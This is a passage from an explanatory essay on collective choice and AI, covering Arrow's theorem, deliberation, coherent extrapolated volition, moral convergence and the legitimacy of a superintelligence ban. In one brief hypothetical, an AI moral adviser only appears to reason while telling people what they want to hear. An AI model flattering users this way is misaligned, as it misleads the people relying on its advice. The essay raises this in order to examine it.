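The committee can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion, or by voting only on the conclusion. Condorcet's jury theorem supports voting on the premises if these are questions of fact. When members judge independently and each is more likely right than wrong, the majority is more reliable than any one of them. If three members are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. But people who take their view of AI from the same few commentators aren't independent, and how much danger is too much isn't purely a question of fact. Voting on the premises also gives Hugo a reason to lie, because he can block the slowdown by denying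 that AI is dangerous, although he believes that it is.

### A shared line between the options

Each of these theorems shows that no rule can meet every condition on a certain list, so dropping a condition may offer a way out. The most promising one to drop is unrestricted domain. Suppose the pausers still want a pause most but come to prefer regulation to a race. Regulation then beats a race by 60 to 40 and a pause by 75 to 25, which removes the cycle without changing anyone's first choice.

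The new rankings are single-peaked, which means the options fit on one line, here from race through regulation to pause, and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting produces no cycles. The winner against every other option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

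Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when preferences are single-peaked and a rule picks the median favourite, nobody gains by misreporting their preferences. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents single-peakedness as one way to make precise the idea that manipulation stops being a problem when preferences are similar enough. Moulin's guarantee doesn't cover societies whose preferences aren't single-peaked. Preferences about AI policy may well not be, since one voter might welcome a fast public project and dread a fast private one, while another cares only about speed.

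Discussion can bring people closer to ordering the options along the same line, at least on some subjects. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, analysed nine Deliberative Polls covering 13 issues. In a Deliberative Poll, the organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing material. Participants then spend a weekend meeting in small groups and questioning competing experts, before the organisers interview them again.

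The score was the largest share of participants whose rankings fit a single line. In the original example, 75% of voters fit the line from race to pause, so the score is 0.75. It rises to 1 once the pausers switch. Across the 13 issues, the score rose by 0.101 on average. The biggest rise, from 0.515 to 0.803, came when residents of the New Haven area discussed whether towns should share property tax revenue.

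People seem to have achieved this through greater meta-consensus, which means agreement on which values, facts and options count and on what the dispute is about. They didn't converge on an answer, as agreement on first choices rose on only four issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues use energy to show how meta-consensus might form. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is somewhere in between. They can then place all three on a line from cheapest to cleanest and still disagree about which point on it is best.

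Two findings suggest that the discussion itself caused the rise. The score rose by 0.147 among participants who ended the weekend well informed and by 0.052 among the rest. In New Haven, half the participants discussed taxes first and half discussed the local airport first. Each group's score on taxes rose largely or entirely around the time it discussed taxes.

But nine of the 13 issues concerned electricity in Texas. On the three that already had a lot of public attention (the airport, the British monarchy and Australia's head of state), the average score didn't rise. List and colleagues suggest that earlier public debate had already raised it.

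However, on a scale that corrects for the number of options, the three prominent issues started only slightly closer to a single line than the obscure ones, so they had plenty of room to improve. Among the less informed participants, the score on the prominent issues fell by 0.106. Three issues are too few to show why. AI was a low priority for most American voters in June 2026 but has become prominent since, so the encouraging evidence from obscure issues may already apply to it less. Critics also object that agreeing on one dimension is hard. People who see AI as a question of safety and people who see it as a question of who holds power would have to place the options along the same line.

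### Other ways out, and what they cost

Rankings leave out how strongly people feel. Arrow excluded that information because he saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Sen later showed that putting a number on each person's preferences doesn't help unless the numbers are comparable between people. If they are, society can add them up, or give more votes to those with more at stake. But somebody has to decide whose stake is larger, and a voter who fears extinction and a voter with a disease that AI might cure could both claim the largest.

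Grades are less demanding than numbers. Suppose the racers grade R excellent, G good and P terrible. The regulators grade G excellent, P poor and R terrible, and the pausers grade P excellent, R poor and G terrible. When each policy's grades are listed from best to worst, the middle grade is "good" for G and "poor" for the other two, so G wins. Picking the option with the highest middle grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem didn't cover this possibility. But people must mean roughly the same thing by "terrible". If their standards might differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

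Most real elections give up independence instead, which lets voters' views of a third option affect the result between the other two. Plurality rule and the Borda count both do this. This exposes elections to strategic voting and sometimes produces a perverse winner. For example, plurality rule elects an option that 66% of voters rank last if the other 34% rank it first and the 66% split their first choices evenly between two other options.

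Weakening social ordering does not help much. Gibbard proved that if society's strict preferences must still be transitive but its ties need not be, any rule that satisfies Arrow's other conditions creates an oligarchy. Its members get their way when they agree, and each can veto any strict preference that conflicts with their own. If everyone belongs to the oligarchy, the rule is at least fair. But then race, regulation and pause all tie, because each is some group's favourite and that group will veto ranking it below another option.

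Even the Pareto condition is less convincing when a shared preference rests on incompatible forecasts. Two men may both prefer a duel to peace because each expects to win, but at least one of them must be wrong. Two governments could both prefer an AI race for the same reason, and their agreement would be a poor guide to what is good for them. Still, once people agree on the likely consequences, it is hard to justify overriding a preference they all share.

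A society can also divide the outcome among the groups instead of choosing a single winner. It could split a research budget 40-35-25 among projects that the three groups favour, or fill a legislature in proportion to votes. This works for things that can be divided, but closing a quarter of a country's AI laboratories wouldn't give people who want a pause a quarter of what they want, because the race would continue in the rest. Another option is to draw one ballot at random, which would give each group a proportional chance of getting its first choice and give no voter a reason to lie. But it would also create a 40% chance of a race when 60% of voters prefer a pause to a race, which is hard to defend for a decision that may be irreversible.

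### Does Arrow rule out a common aim for AI?

*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) draws a much larger conclusion from the theorem. It argues that asking AI to act in humanity's best interests is a misconception. Citing Arrow, it claims that nobody can coherently define society's best interest without giving up fairness or consistency, or accepting a dictator.

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule works for every possible combination of rankings, but a rule may still work for the rankings people actually have. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) distinguish an Arrovian impossibility, where no single rule meets a requirement in every case, from an impasse, a particular case in which no decision meets it. A society can face an Arrovian impossibility without ever reaching an impasse. For instance, when the pausers rank P-G-R, regulation beats both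 rivals, and the theorem gives no reason to call that result incoherent.

In 1976, Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions of the theorem for a single set of rankings. These versions don't clearly rescue the argument, because they replace independence with a stronger condition. Under this condition, society must treat any two pairs of options alike if people's preferences over them have the same pattern. Suppose Peter is rich, Paul is poor, and each wants more money for himself. Paul would favor a transfer from Peter to him and Peter would oppose it, and the same would be true if Paul were the rich one. Society must then judge both transfers the same way, because the condition excludes any information about who is poor. A society that cares about equality or rights has good reason to reject this condition.

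Sornette and colleagues also concede that people share one aim, the survival of humanity. They call it a negative constraint because it offers no guidance on trade-offs. That is fair, but such constraints can still be very useful. If everyone ranks human extinction below every other outcome, the Pareto condition requires society to do the same. Arrow's theorem doesn't prevent an AI system from serving that aim, or from meeting the widely shared demand that people stay in control.

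Their argument is stronger for an AI system that has to answer millions of contested questions. Its developers can't inspect each set of preferences and then choose a suitable rule, so they need something closer to the general rule that Arrow studied. Preference training, which adjusts a model using people's judgments of its answers, is in effect such a voting rule. The developers must then decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments, so that decision is not purely technical.

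### When options have no ranking

Arrow assumed that everyone can rank all the options, possibly with ties. If Berlin was right that some values have no common scale, a thoughtful voter may be unable to rank a free but risky future against a safe but closely watched one. Spizzirri gives the smaller example of a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy.

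Conflicts of this kind can also arise within one person. Experimenters have found people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1954 May suggested that this happens because they choose whichever option is better on more criteria, as if the criteria were voting. The philosopher Susan Hurley denied that Arrow's theorem carries over to moral values. She argued that a value such as mercy, unlike a voter, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so a rule for combining values doesn't have to work for every possible ranking.

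Society could accept an incomplete ranking, placing one option above another only when everyone prefers it. This never produces a cycle and doesn't force anyone to compare options they can't compare. In the example, it would rank G above slow regulation but leave race, regulation and pause unranked against each other. So it can remove options that are worse for everybody, but it can't settle the main dispute.

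The cycle also remains if some people can't compare every pair of options. If the pausers couldn't compare a race with regulation, R would still beat G by 40 to 35, and the other two results wouldn't change. The country could still choose by a vote or by lot, but the winner's supporters couldn't claim that the procedure had found the best option, and the losers would need some other reason to accept the outcome.

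## Would people come to share the same values if they reflected more?

Social choice theory mostly takes people's preferences as given. But people change their minds, and if everyone would want the same future after enough thought, voting rules would have much less conflict to handle. Moral convergence means that people who start with different values come to share the same values after reflection. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, the philosopher William MacAskill writes that a surprising number of people expect something like this, including some who don't believe in objective moral truths. They think that even a single world ruler would have quite a good chance of reaching a near-best future.

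### How much disagreement is error?

The hope that reflection would lead people to the same values depends on moral disagreement being mostly error. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, so better evidence could settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) describes several other sources of error suggested by moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Thomas Nagel and Russ Shafer-Landau suggested that self-interest makes people resist moral views that condemn what they want to do. David Brink blamed a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit thought secular moral reasoning was still young, so it was reasonable to hope for the kind of convergence the sciences have achieved.

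Some disagreements are harder to explain this way. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett attributed the difference to a Southern culture of honour that permits harsh responses to minor insults. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, for whom a reputation for violence helped deter cattle thieves. The philosophers John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich argued that Northerners and Southerners might well still disagree about whether such responses are acceptable under ideal conditions, since neither side seems to have missed a fact.

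A realist can reply that neither side has reflected enough. That may be true, but it is hard to test because philosophers disagree about what competent reflection involves. Without an agreed test, a realist could blame any surviving disagreement on too little thought. According to the encyclopedia, confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive are premature, so it is unclear what share of moral disputes depends on facts. A large share of the dispute over slowing AI down seems to, so better evidence could narrow it even if nobody's values changed.

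### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that if the makers of a superintelligent AI could give it any goal, they should have it do what humanity would want after reflection. The AI would act on people's reflective wishes only as far as those wishes agree.

His basic example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would choose that box if he knew the facts. The AI would work out each person's volition by predicting what they would want if they

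- knew more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was;
- thought faster, and so noticed better plans that they would otherwise have needed another week to find;
- were more the people they wished they were. If Fred decides to kill Steve out of a hatred that he wishes he didn't feel, the AI leaves that decision out of his volition;
- had grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes how people would influence one another.

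The AI has to predict the combined effect of these exercises rather than treat them separately. It must also respect people's wishes about the prediction, such as which of their desires to include. It then looks for agreement among the resulting volitions.

Yudkowsky expected some of people's wishes to conflict even after reflection. He didn't want a simple majority vote, because a strong and settled wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also required less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If humanity's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut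 down safely instead of guessing.

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't assume that everyone's values would converge. But if they don't, the problems of collective choice remain. Weighing one person's strong wish against another's weak one requires the comparisons between people that Arrow excluded.

Yudkowsky made even these rules provisional. The AI would first ask what system people wanted, and they might prefer something quite different. He worried that if the starting rules required too much compromise, people could never replace a bad design. Because the rules could change, no right would be secure, and he accepted that 80% of the extrapolated population might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. As a safeguard, he considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted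 outcome and could only approve it or stop the project.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, recommends that the AI leave people alone wherever their wishes don't agree. For example, the AI should stop a hostile AI from killing everyone, but it shouldn't choose people's pizza toppings. People can eat different pizzas, but this approach doesn't work for a choice that everyone has to share, such as whether to race ahead with AI or pause, because leaving people alone would in practice let the racers decide.

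### Why include everyone?

People who distrust one another might still accept this procedure before they know its result. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that an experiment should settle it. The comparison is imperfect because the scientists are asking the same question, while two people's wishes after reflection could differ without either person being mistaken. Arbital describes such differences as likely.

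Suppose Alice wants the AI to follow the wishes she would have after more reflection, and Bob wants it to follow his. Neither can easily persuade Carol, who has no reason to prefer Alice's wishes or Bob's unless either set is likely to match her own. All three could settle on including everybody's wishes. This is a Schelling point, an option that people settle on because it is the obvious one.

In *Aligned to whom?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this argument to recommend including all living humans. They call this the "obvious default coordination point", without calling it ideal. Animals and others would count to the extent that living people care about them, or would care after reflection.

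A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that giving everyone equal weight is the obvious choice. A rich person might propose weighting people by their current influence, a traditionalist might include the dead, and a parent of many children might include future generations. The commenter adds that equal weights would greatly reduce the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator. This objection seems strong, because the people with the most power to block the plan would also have the most to lose from it.

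Arbital also suggests a check that makes the scheme less equal. People who had contributed to the AI project would vote, through their own extrapolated wishes, on whether to accept everyone else's result. Arbital proposes this because most of humanity might, even after reflection, approve of creating and enslaving artificial people. The precaution is understandable, but it gives insiders a veto, and rivals outside the project would have reason to want one too.

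Yudkowsky and Soares consider the question a distraction for now, because nobody can reliably give an AI any particular goal. They think governments could ban superintelligence without agreeing on what it should do, since almost everyone wants to survive.

### The case against convergence

In *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay for the research group Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) conclude that convergence is unlikely. By their standard, most people with power would have to reach the correct moral view and be strongly motivated to act on it. They set the standard this high because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the value available. On that assumption, two groups could agree about nearly everything and still each regard the other's ideal future as a huge loss.

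They argue that people with very different outlooks already agree in valuing health, wealth and autonomy, but that these goods are useful for almost any aim. Suppose one person thinks a good life is a pleasant one, while another thinks it is one where people get what they want. Today they both support curing diseases. With much better technology, the first might favour a state of constant bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might consider that a disaster.

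Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Cases like this suggest that people can come to share a moral view without having reasoned their way to it. (They don't show that the view is wrong, of course.)

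The next premise is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare them to walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions, and who must still be near each other after 10 metres but may be very far apart after 100 miles. Advanced technology could take people further from where they started by letting them alter their own minds.

But this analogy only applies if the walkers have no common destination. If they are all looking for the same mountain, a longer walk will bring them together, even if they start far apart. So present closeness is weak evidence of later agreement, but we can't conclude from the analogy that reflection drives people apart. That depends on whether something, such as a moral truth or a very strong argument, leads them to the same values.

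Moral realists think there is a moral truth to find. Enoch argues in *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism?* that disagreement doesn't undermine a strong form of realism. Even if he is right, people might not act on the truth. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the correct moral view to seem strange, even alien, to most people. If believing a moral claim automatically motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that would require them to give up a lot. If it doesn't, they may accept a claim without acting on it. Many people already seem to respond to moral claims about giving to charity in one of these ways.

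If moral realism is false, there is little reason to expect reflection to lead different people to the same values. Even two people who wanted to create as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has had yet, and on what sort of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Other moral views leave more questions open, such as how to trade one good off against another. Human nature might give people similar starting points, but Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think it is specific enough to give them all the same answers.

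### Has history been moving towards agreement?

The best historical evidence for convergence is the spread of liberal values. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the World Values Survey, which has found that people generally move from traditional towards secular values, and from a concern with survival towards self-expression, as their countries industrialise and then move to a knowledge economy. Views on slavery, democracy and the status of women have also changed greatly over the past few centuries, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies.

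One explanation for the spread of liberal values is that people have become wiser and better educated, which would be a good reason to expect more convergence. The essay offers three others. Liberal values may have spread because liberal countries happened to industrialise first and win major wars. They may suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case the trend could stop once AI does most of the work. Or trade and the risk of war may have given countries an incentive to conform. Countries' values can also move in the same direction without converging, because if rich countries change faster than poor ones, the gap between them grows.

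Past moral progress also relied heavily on people speaking up for themselves, for example by protesting and going on strike. Chickens can't do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Developers could design digital minds that never complain, however badly people treat them. A society could therefore keep improving its treatment of everyone who objects and still make terrible mistakes.

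These arguments make exact convergence look unlikely, but people like Ruth and Tomas can agree on a policy without it. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in partial convergence combined with moral trade, an exchange that leaves each side better off by its own moral view.

### Would AI advice bring people together?

Advanced AI could do far more moral reasoning than people can. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that each person could run billions of simulations of themselves reflecting for millions of years. Advice from this reflection would probably correct many mistakes of fact and logic. Other disagreements might remain, because people would start from different intuitions and ask their advisers to reason in different ways.

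People might also restrict what their AI advisers could question. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A religious believer or a committed environmentalist could use an AI in the same way. People who care mainly about themselves would ask how to get more of what they want. All of these people could receive excellent advice without coming to share the same values.

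It may also be hard to build an AI that gives good moral advice. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Fin Moorhouse notes that developers can train a skill more easily when they have plenty of uncontroversial right answers. Morality has few of these, so an AI might only appear to reason about it while telling people what they want to hear. If each person's AI did this, people's views could move further apart. If almost everyone relied on the same system, their views might become more alike, but that could be another case of conformity.

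Even honest advice might not persuade anyone. Suppose you are about to buy your partner a birthday present, and you suspect that after countless years of reflection you would spend the money on strangers instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that you would change your plans. They suspect that most people would find the idea confusing, expect reflection to leave their views unchanged, or see their reflective self as an undesirable alien. Their guess is plausible because people take advice more readily when they can follow the reasons, and a short conversation may not be enough to explain a conclusion that took a million simulated years to reach.

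Yudkowsky recognised part of this problem, writing that a friend shouldn't claim to act on your behalf once you have heard the argument and still disagree. But he made an exception for a superintelligent AI, because some wishes could be fatal. He also thought it shouldn't argue with people or even show them its reasoning, in case they stopped developing their own philosophies. People might then have to live with a verdict they hadn't reached and couldn't check.

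### Who chooses how to reflect?

Different methods of reflection could lead the same person to different values. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. Suppose an altruist knows it would change her too. If her ideal reflection includes reading the novel, she becomes an egoist who thinks she has learned something important; otherwise, she stays an altruist who thinks she has avoided brainwashing. She couldn't tell which is right just by knowing all the facts.

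A person deciding how to reflect on her values could choose the method she now prefers, but her present preferences might be confused or mistaken. She could ask which method she would prefer after ideal reflection, but she would first need to know what counts as ideal reflection. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that can't agree on a voting procedure to use the best procedure to choose one. He concludes that people can treat their imagined wiser selves as advisers, but must still decide how far to trust them. The choice of method would matter less if many methods led to similar values, but nobody knows whether they would.

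A whole society faces the same difficulty, and its members also dispute who gets to choose. In Yudkowsky's plan, the programmers choose the starting method. He admitted that their choice might have a huge effect on humanity's future, even if they sincerely tried to hand the decision to everyone else.

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested a slower alternative, the long reflection. Once humanity was reasonably safe from catastrophe, it would postpone irreversible decisions, perhaps for a very long time, while people worked out what they valued. People would reflect for themselves, so they could follow the arguments and object to the method. They could also try several methods side by side, and wouldn't have to assume that everyone would converge.

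A long reflection would still need an agreement before it began. Somebody would have to decide which choices must wait, stop impatient groups from making them anyway, and decide when the waiting should end. A group already certain of its values would gain little from taking part, and a group winning an AI race would give up its lead.

People also disagree about when to pause AI. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, one participant wanted to pause now, partly so that people could make AI systems better at philosophy before relying on them. Another replied that a pause might be ten times more useful once AI was capable enough to help. Waiting would make more capable AI advisers available, but it would also give whoever controlled them more time to make decisions that later reflection couldn't undo.

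## What makes a decision legitimate to those who oppose it?

If reflection won't bring everyone to the same values, some people will have to live with decisions about AI that they think are wrong. A decision is legitimate if it gives those people reason to accept it anyway, as with the company head who consented to a licensing law she thought mistaken. Philosophers disagree about where such a reason could come from. Most of their theories concern the citizens of one country, which leaves open whether foreigners and future people have a claim to be heard.

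The Statement on Superintelligence is a useful test of these theories because it makes public acceptance a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute launched the statement in October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. It calls for a ban on development until there is "strong public buy-in" and wide agreement among scientists that developers can build superintelligence "safely and controllably". According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. By mid-2026 the institute listed 134,015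 signatures.

The Statement doesn't define buy-in. A poll is one way to measure it. Hardin reports a US survey in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone who didn't support unregulated development, including the roughly three in ten who didn't support the ban either. AI companies could cite their many users as evidence of buy-in, but using a chatbot is at most tacit consent. People in the minority could also ask why a poll result or a user count should bind them.

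### Reasons that everyone could accept

The philosopher John Rawls observed that free people who reason well still disagree about religion and the good life, and he called the causes of this disagreement the burdens of judgment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* lists several: evidence conflicts, concepts are vague, and people's experience affects how they weigh values against each other. So someone can reject your religion, or your hopes for AI, without being stupid or selfish. Rawls thought it unfair to settle the basic terms of people's lives by a doctrine they reasonably reject.

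Rawls's alternative was public reason. When citizens and officials decide constitutional matters or questions of basic justice, they should rely on reasons that all reasonable people could accept, such as equal liberty or equality of opportunity. Each person can then find further support for the shared principles in their own religion or philosophy. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Ruth and Tomas could belong to one while wanting completely different futures, as long as they both thought the principles were just.

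By this standard, the public would buy in to superintelligence once reasonable people could accept a case for it based on safety, liberty and a fair share of the benefits. The objection that such machines usurp God's place wouldn't count, nor would Ruth's hope of filling space with new minds. Forecasts are harder to handle, because Rawls wanted public arguments to use widely accepted truths, and science only where it is uncontroversial. While experts still dispute the danger, neither side can rest its case on its own prediction. The scientific consensus that the signatories ask for would solve this problem, but a government needs some policy in the meantime.

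Critics such as Jürgen Habermas object that Rawls built too much into the word "reasonable". The people he calls reasonable already want fair terms of cooperation and accept the burdens of judgment, so their agreement is unsurprising and gives nobody outside the group a reason to obey. Rawls's defenders answer that every theory has to leave some people out, and that a law against murder, for example, doesn't need to be acceptable to murderers. That seems right, but it is hard to decide whom to leave out. Ruth is presumably reasonable. Someone who would accept a large chance of killing everybody else to get the future Ruth wants is not offering fair terms, but people disagree about how large the chance is.

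### Fair principles for AI

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this approach to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020). Suppose a developer discovered the true moral theory. Evidence and argument still wouldn't persuade everyone, so a powerful AI built on the theory would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. Gabriel concluded that developers should look for principles that people with different values widely regard as fair, whether or not they are true.

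He considered three ways to find them. The first was a global overlapping consensus, with human rights as the best candidate. People already support these rights for different reasons: some think life is sacred, some see rights as a contract between state and citizen, and others see them as a proven way to reduce harm. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid things, so they give an AI little guidance about which goals to pursue. Rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support.

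Published AI principles have a similar weakness. Gabriel cites a 2019 review of 84 documents by Jobin and colleagues, who found that the documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were underrepresented. Gabriel thought it might be premature to speak of an overlapping consensus.

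His second method was Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expected them to choose safety, probably human control, and perhaps a rule that AI must benefit the worst-off most. Robinson objects that people can dispute both what they would choose behind the veil and how much a hypothetical choice matters. The Statement illustrates the first problem. People who didn't know whether they were dying of a disease that superintelligence could cure or were young and healthy with decades to lose could support or oppose a ban.

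The third method was voting and public discussion, which Gabriel thought could make principles binding because people had actually endorsed them. His later work with Geoff Keeling also relies on actual procedures. In a talk on that work, *A Matter of Principle* (Gabriel, 2025), he criticised two popular aims for AI: following its users' intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. Both leave many situations open, and neither addresses what developers owe to other people the system affects. He proposed aligning AI with principles chosen through a fair process. *Positive Alignment* (2026) concludes that the principles should suit each system's social role and that the people affected should help to set them. An AI that allocates hospital beds might then follow different principles from one that edits news. Agreeing on principles for one role at a time is more manageable, but people who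 disagree about justice may also disagree about which processes are fair.

### Different reasons for the same rule

The philosopher Gerald Gaus thought that people could justify a law to one another without shared reasons, as long as each person had a sufficient reason of their own, which could be religious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* compares this to a trade of apples for bananas, in which both people gain and neither has to know why the other agreed. Philosophers call this a convergence view, though it doesn't require people's moral values to converge.

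The Statement's supporters fit this view well. The AI researcher Stuart Russell described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, while the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous.

But Gaus's view also gives a veto to anyone with a good enough reason to object. He idealised people only modestly, asking what they would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning, so many objections would survive. A patient hoping for a cure could think hard about the ban and still reject it. Gaus answered that people should compare a rule with having no rule, not with their favourite rule. The patient would then lose her veto if she preferred the ban to no rule. Many rules pass this test, and Gaus relied on social evolution to select one. But some opponents would prefer no rule, and social evolution works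 by trial and error, which is a poor method if the first error could be fatal.

### Truces and shallow agreements

In *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000), John Gray argued that people with incommensurable values need a modus vivendi rather than a consensus on justice. A modus vivendi is a truce that each side keeps because it serves its interests. Buy-in would then mean that every group able to wreck the ban would rather keep it than fight over it.

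Rawls had already objected that such truces last only as long as the balance of power. Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century tolerated each other while neither could win, and either would have imposed its faith if it had become strong enough. Gray's defenders can answer that people get used to peace and come to value it. Rawls thought religious toleration had developed this way. But habits take time to form, and AI could change the balance of power quickly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty to put such a ban into practice. They assume that the United States and China won't trust each other, so they rely on tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them. But inspection would mainly warn a government that its rival was cheating, without giving the rival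 a reason to stop.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another kind of limited agreement, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people accept a particular result without settling the theory behind it. For example, they may all want to protect an endangered species, some out of duty to nature and others because the species might yield a medicine. The 14-day limit on growing human embryos for research worked in much the same way. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, suggests that AI developers could learn from how courts help people reach such agreements. A legislature passes a general rule, and court decisions in particular cases give it a practical meaning that people can share while still disagreeing about values.

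Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, objected that a new case can force people back to the theory they avoided. This could happen to the Statement's supporters if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe. Russell's stated reason for the ban would then disappear, but Moore's moral objection might not. Sunstein thought that people seldom have the time or ability to settle deep theory first. He also thought that leaving it open shows respect for the losers, because they lose one decision without being told that their whole outlook is wrong. That is a good argument for imposing the ban without agreeing on why, but an agreement to lift it would need something more.

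### Majorities and open conflict

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in *Law and Disagreement* (1999) that people disagree about justice as well as religion, so they will also dispute any test of legitimacy that requires a just result. But they still need to act together. Waldron proposed deciding by majority vote after open debate, because this gives each person's view equal weight and doesn't require anyone to pretend that the dispute is over. For him, buy-in would mean winning a vote in an elected legislature, and a poll wouldn't be enough.

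A majority might violate a minority's rights. Waldron replied that people also disagree about what rights there are, and that judges who strike down a law settle their own disagreements by majority vote. His argument is weaker for irreversible choices. People can accept losing an ordinary vote partly because they can try to win the next one. If a majority approved a superintelligence that nobody could later control, later votes might have no effect.

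The political theorist Chantal Mouffe is more suspicious of agreement. She holds that every consensus excludes somebody, and that presenting it as the rational answer hides this and drives the excluded towards extremists. In her view, which she calls agonism, democracy should keep conflict open and turn enemies into adversaries, who fight over policy but accept each other's right to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, recalls hearing there that "We need to sell the public on AGI" (artificial general intelligence) or people would be angry and stop the company from building it. Mouffe would have reason to distrust the phrase "buy-in", because a successful sales campaign would produce good poll numbers without settling any conflict.

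Critics say that agonism gives governments no practical guidance, and that adversaries must at least agree on the rules of the contest. Mouffe accepts that adversaries need to share a commitment to liberty and equality, though they will interpret it differently. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) offers a practical version of agonism called provisional consensus. Authorities make decisions, but they give public reasons, record dissent and set out in advance what would trigger a revision. A temporary ban could meet those terms much more easily than a decision to build a superintelligence could.

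### Rule by experts

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan argued that most voters know little about politics and often reason like sports fans. A defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of a jury that ignored the evidence, and Brennan thinks citizens likewise have a right to competent decisions when the stakes are high. He therefore takes the idea of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, seriously. This could mean giving extra votes to people who pass a test, or giving a council of experts a veto.

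David Estlund had criticised this kind of view in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He accepted that some people know more than others, but denied that this gives them the right to rule. He held that political power must be justifiable to every qualified point of view, and that people could reasonably object to any method of picking the wise. An educated elite might, for instance, share biases that nobody has identified. Estlund also thought that fairness wasn't enough, since a coin toss is fair. He favoured democracy because he thought it was the most reliable procedure that avoids such reasonable objections. Brennan responds that people can also reasonably object to being ruled by an ignorant majority.

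The Statement gives both scientists and the public a veto. This seems sensible, because computer scientists know more than voters about whether they can control a system, but not about how much risk a cure for cancer is worth. The two roles overlap, however, because deciding whether superintelligence can be built "safely" involves both questions. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz supports the ban but doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be very low, though not zero. Scientists could estimate the risk, but the public would still have to decide what counts as low enough.

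In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask when the public should decide how AI behaves. If people knew which rules were morally correct, developers could justify an AI's limits by showing that the limits followed those rules. But reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether there is a right answer. This leaves a gap in the justification, which democracy might fill by giving everyone affected a say.

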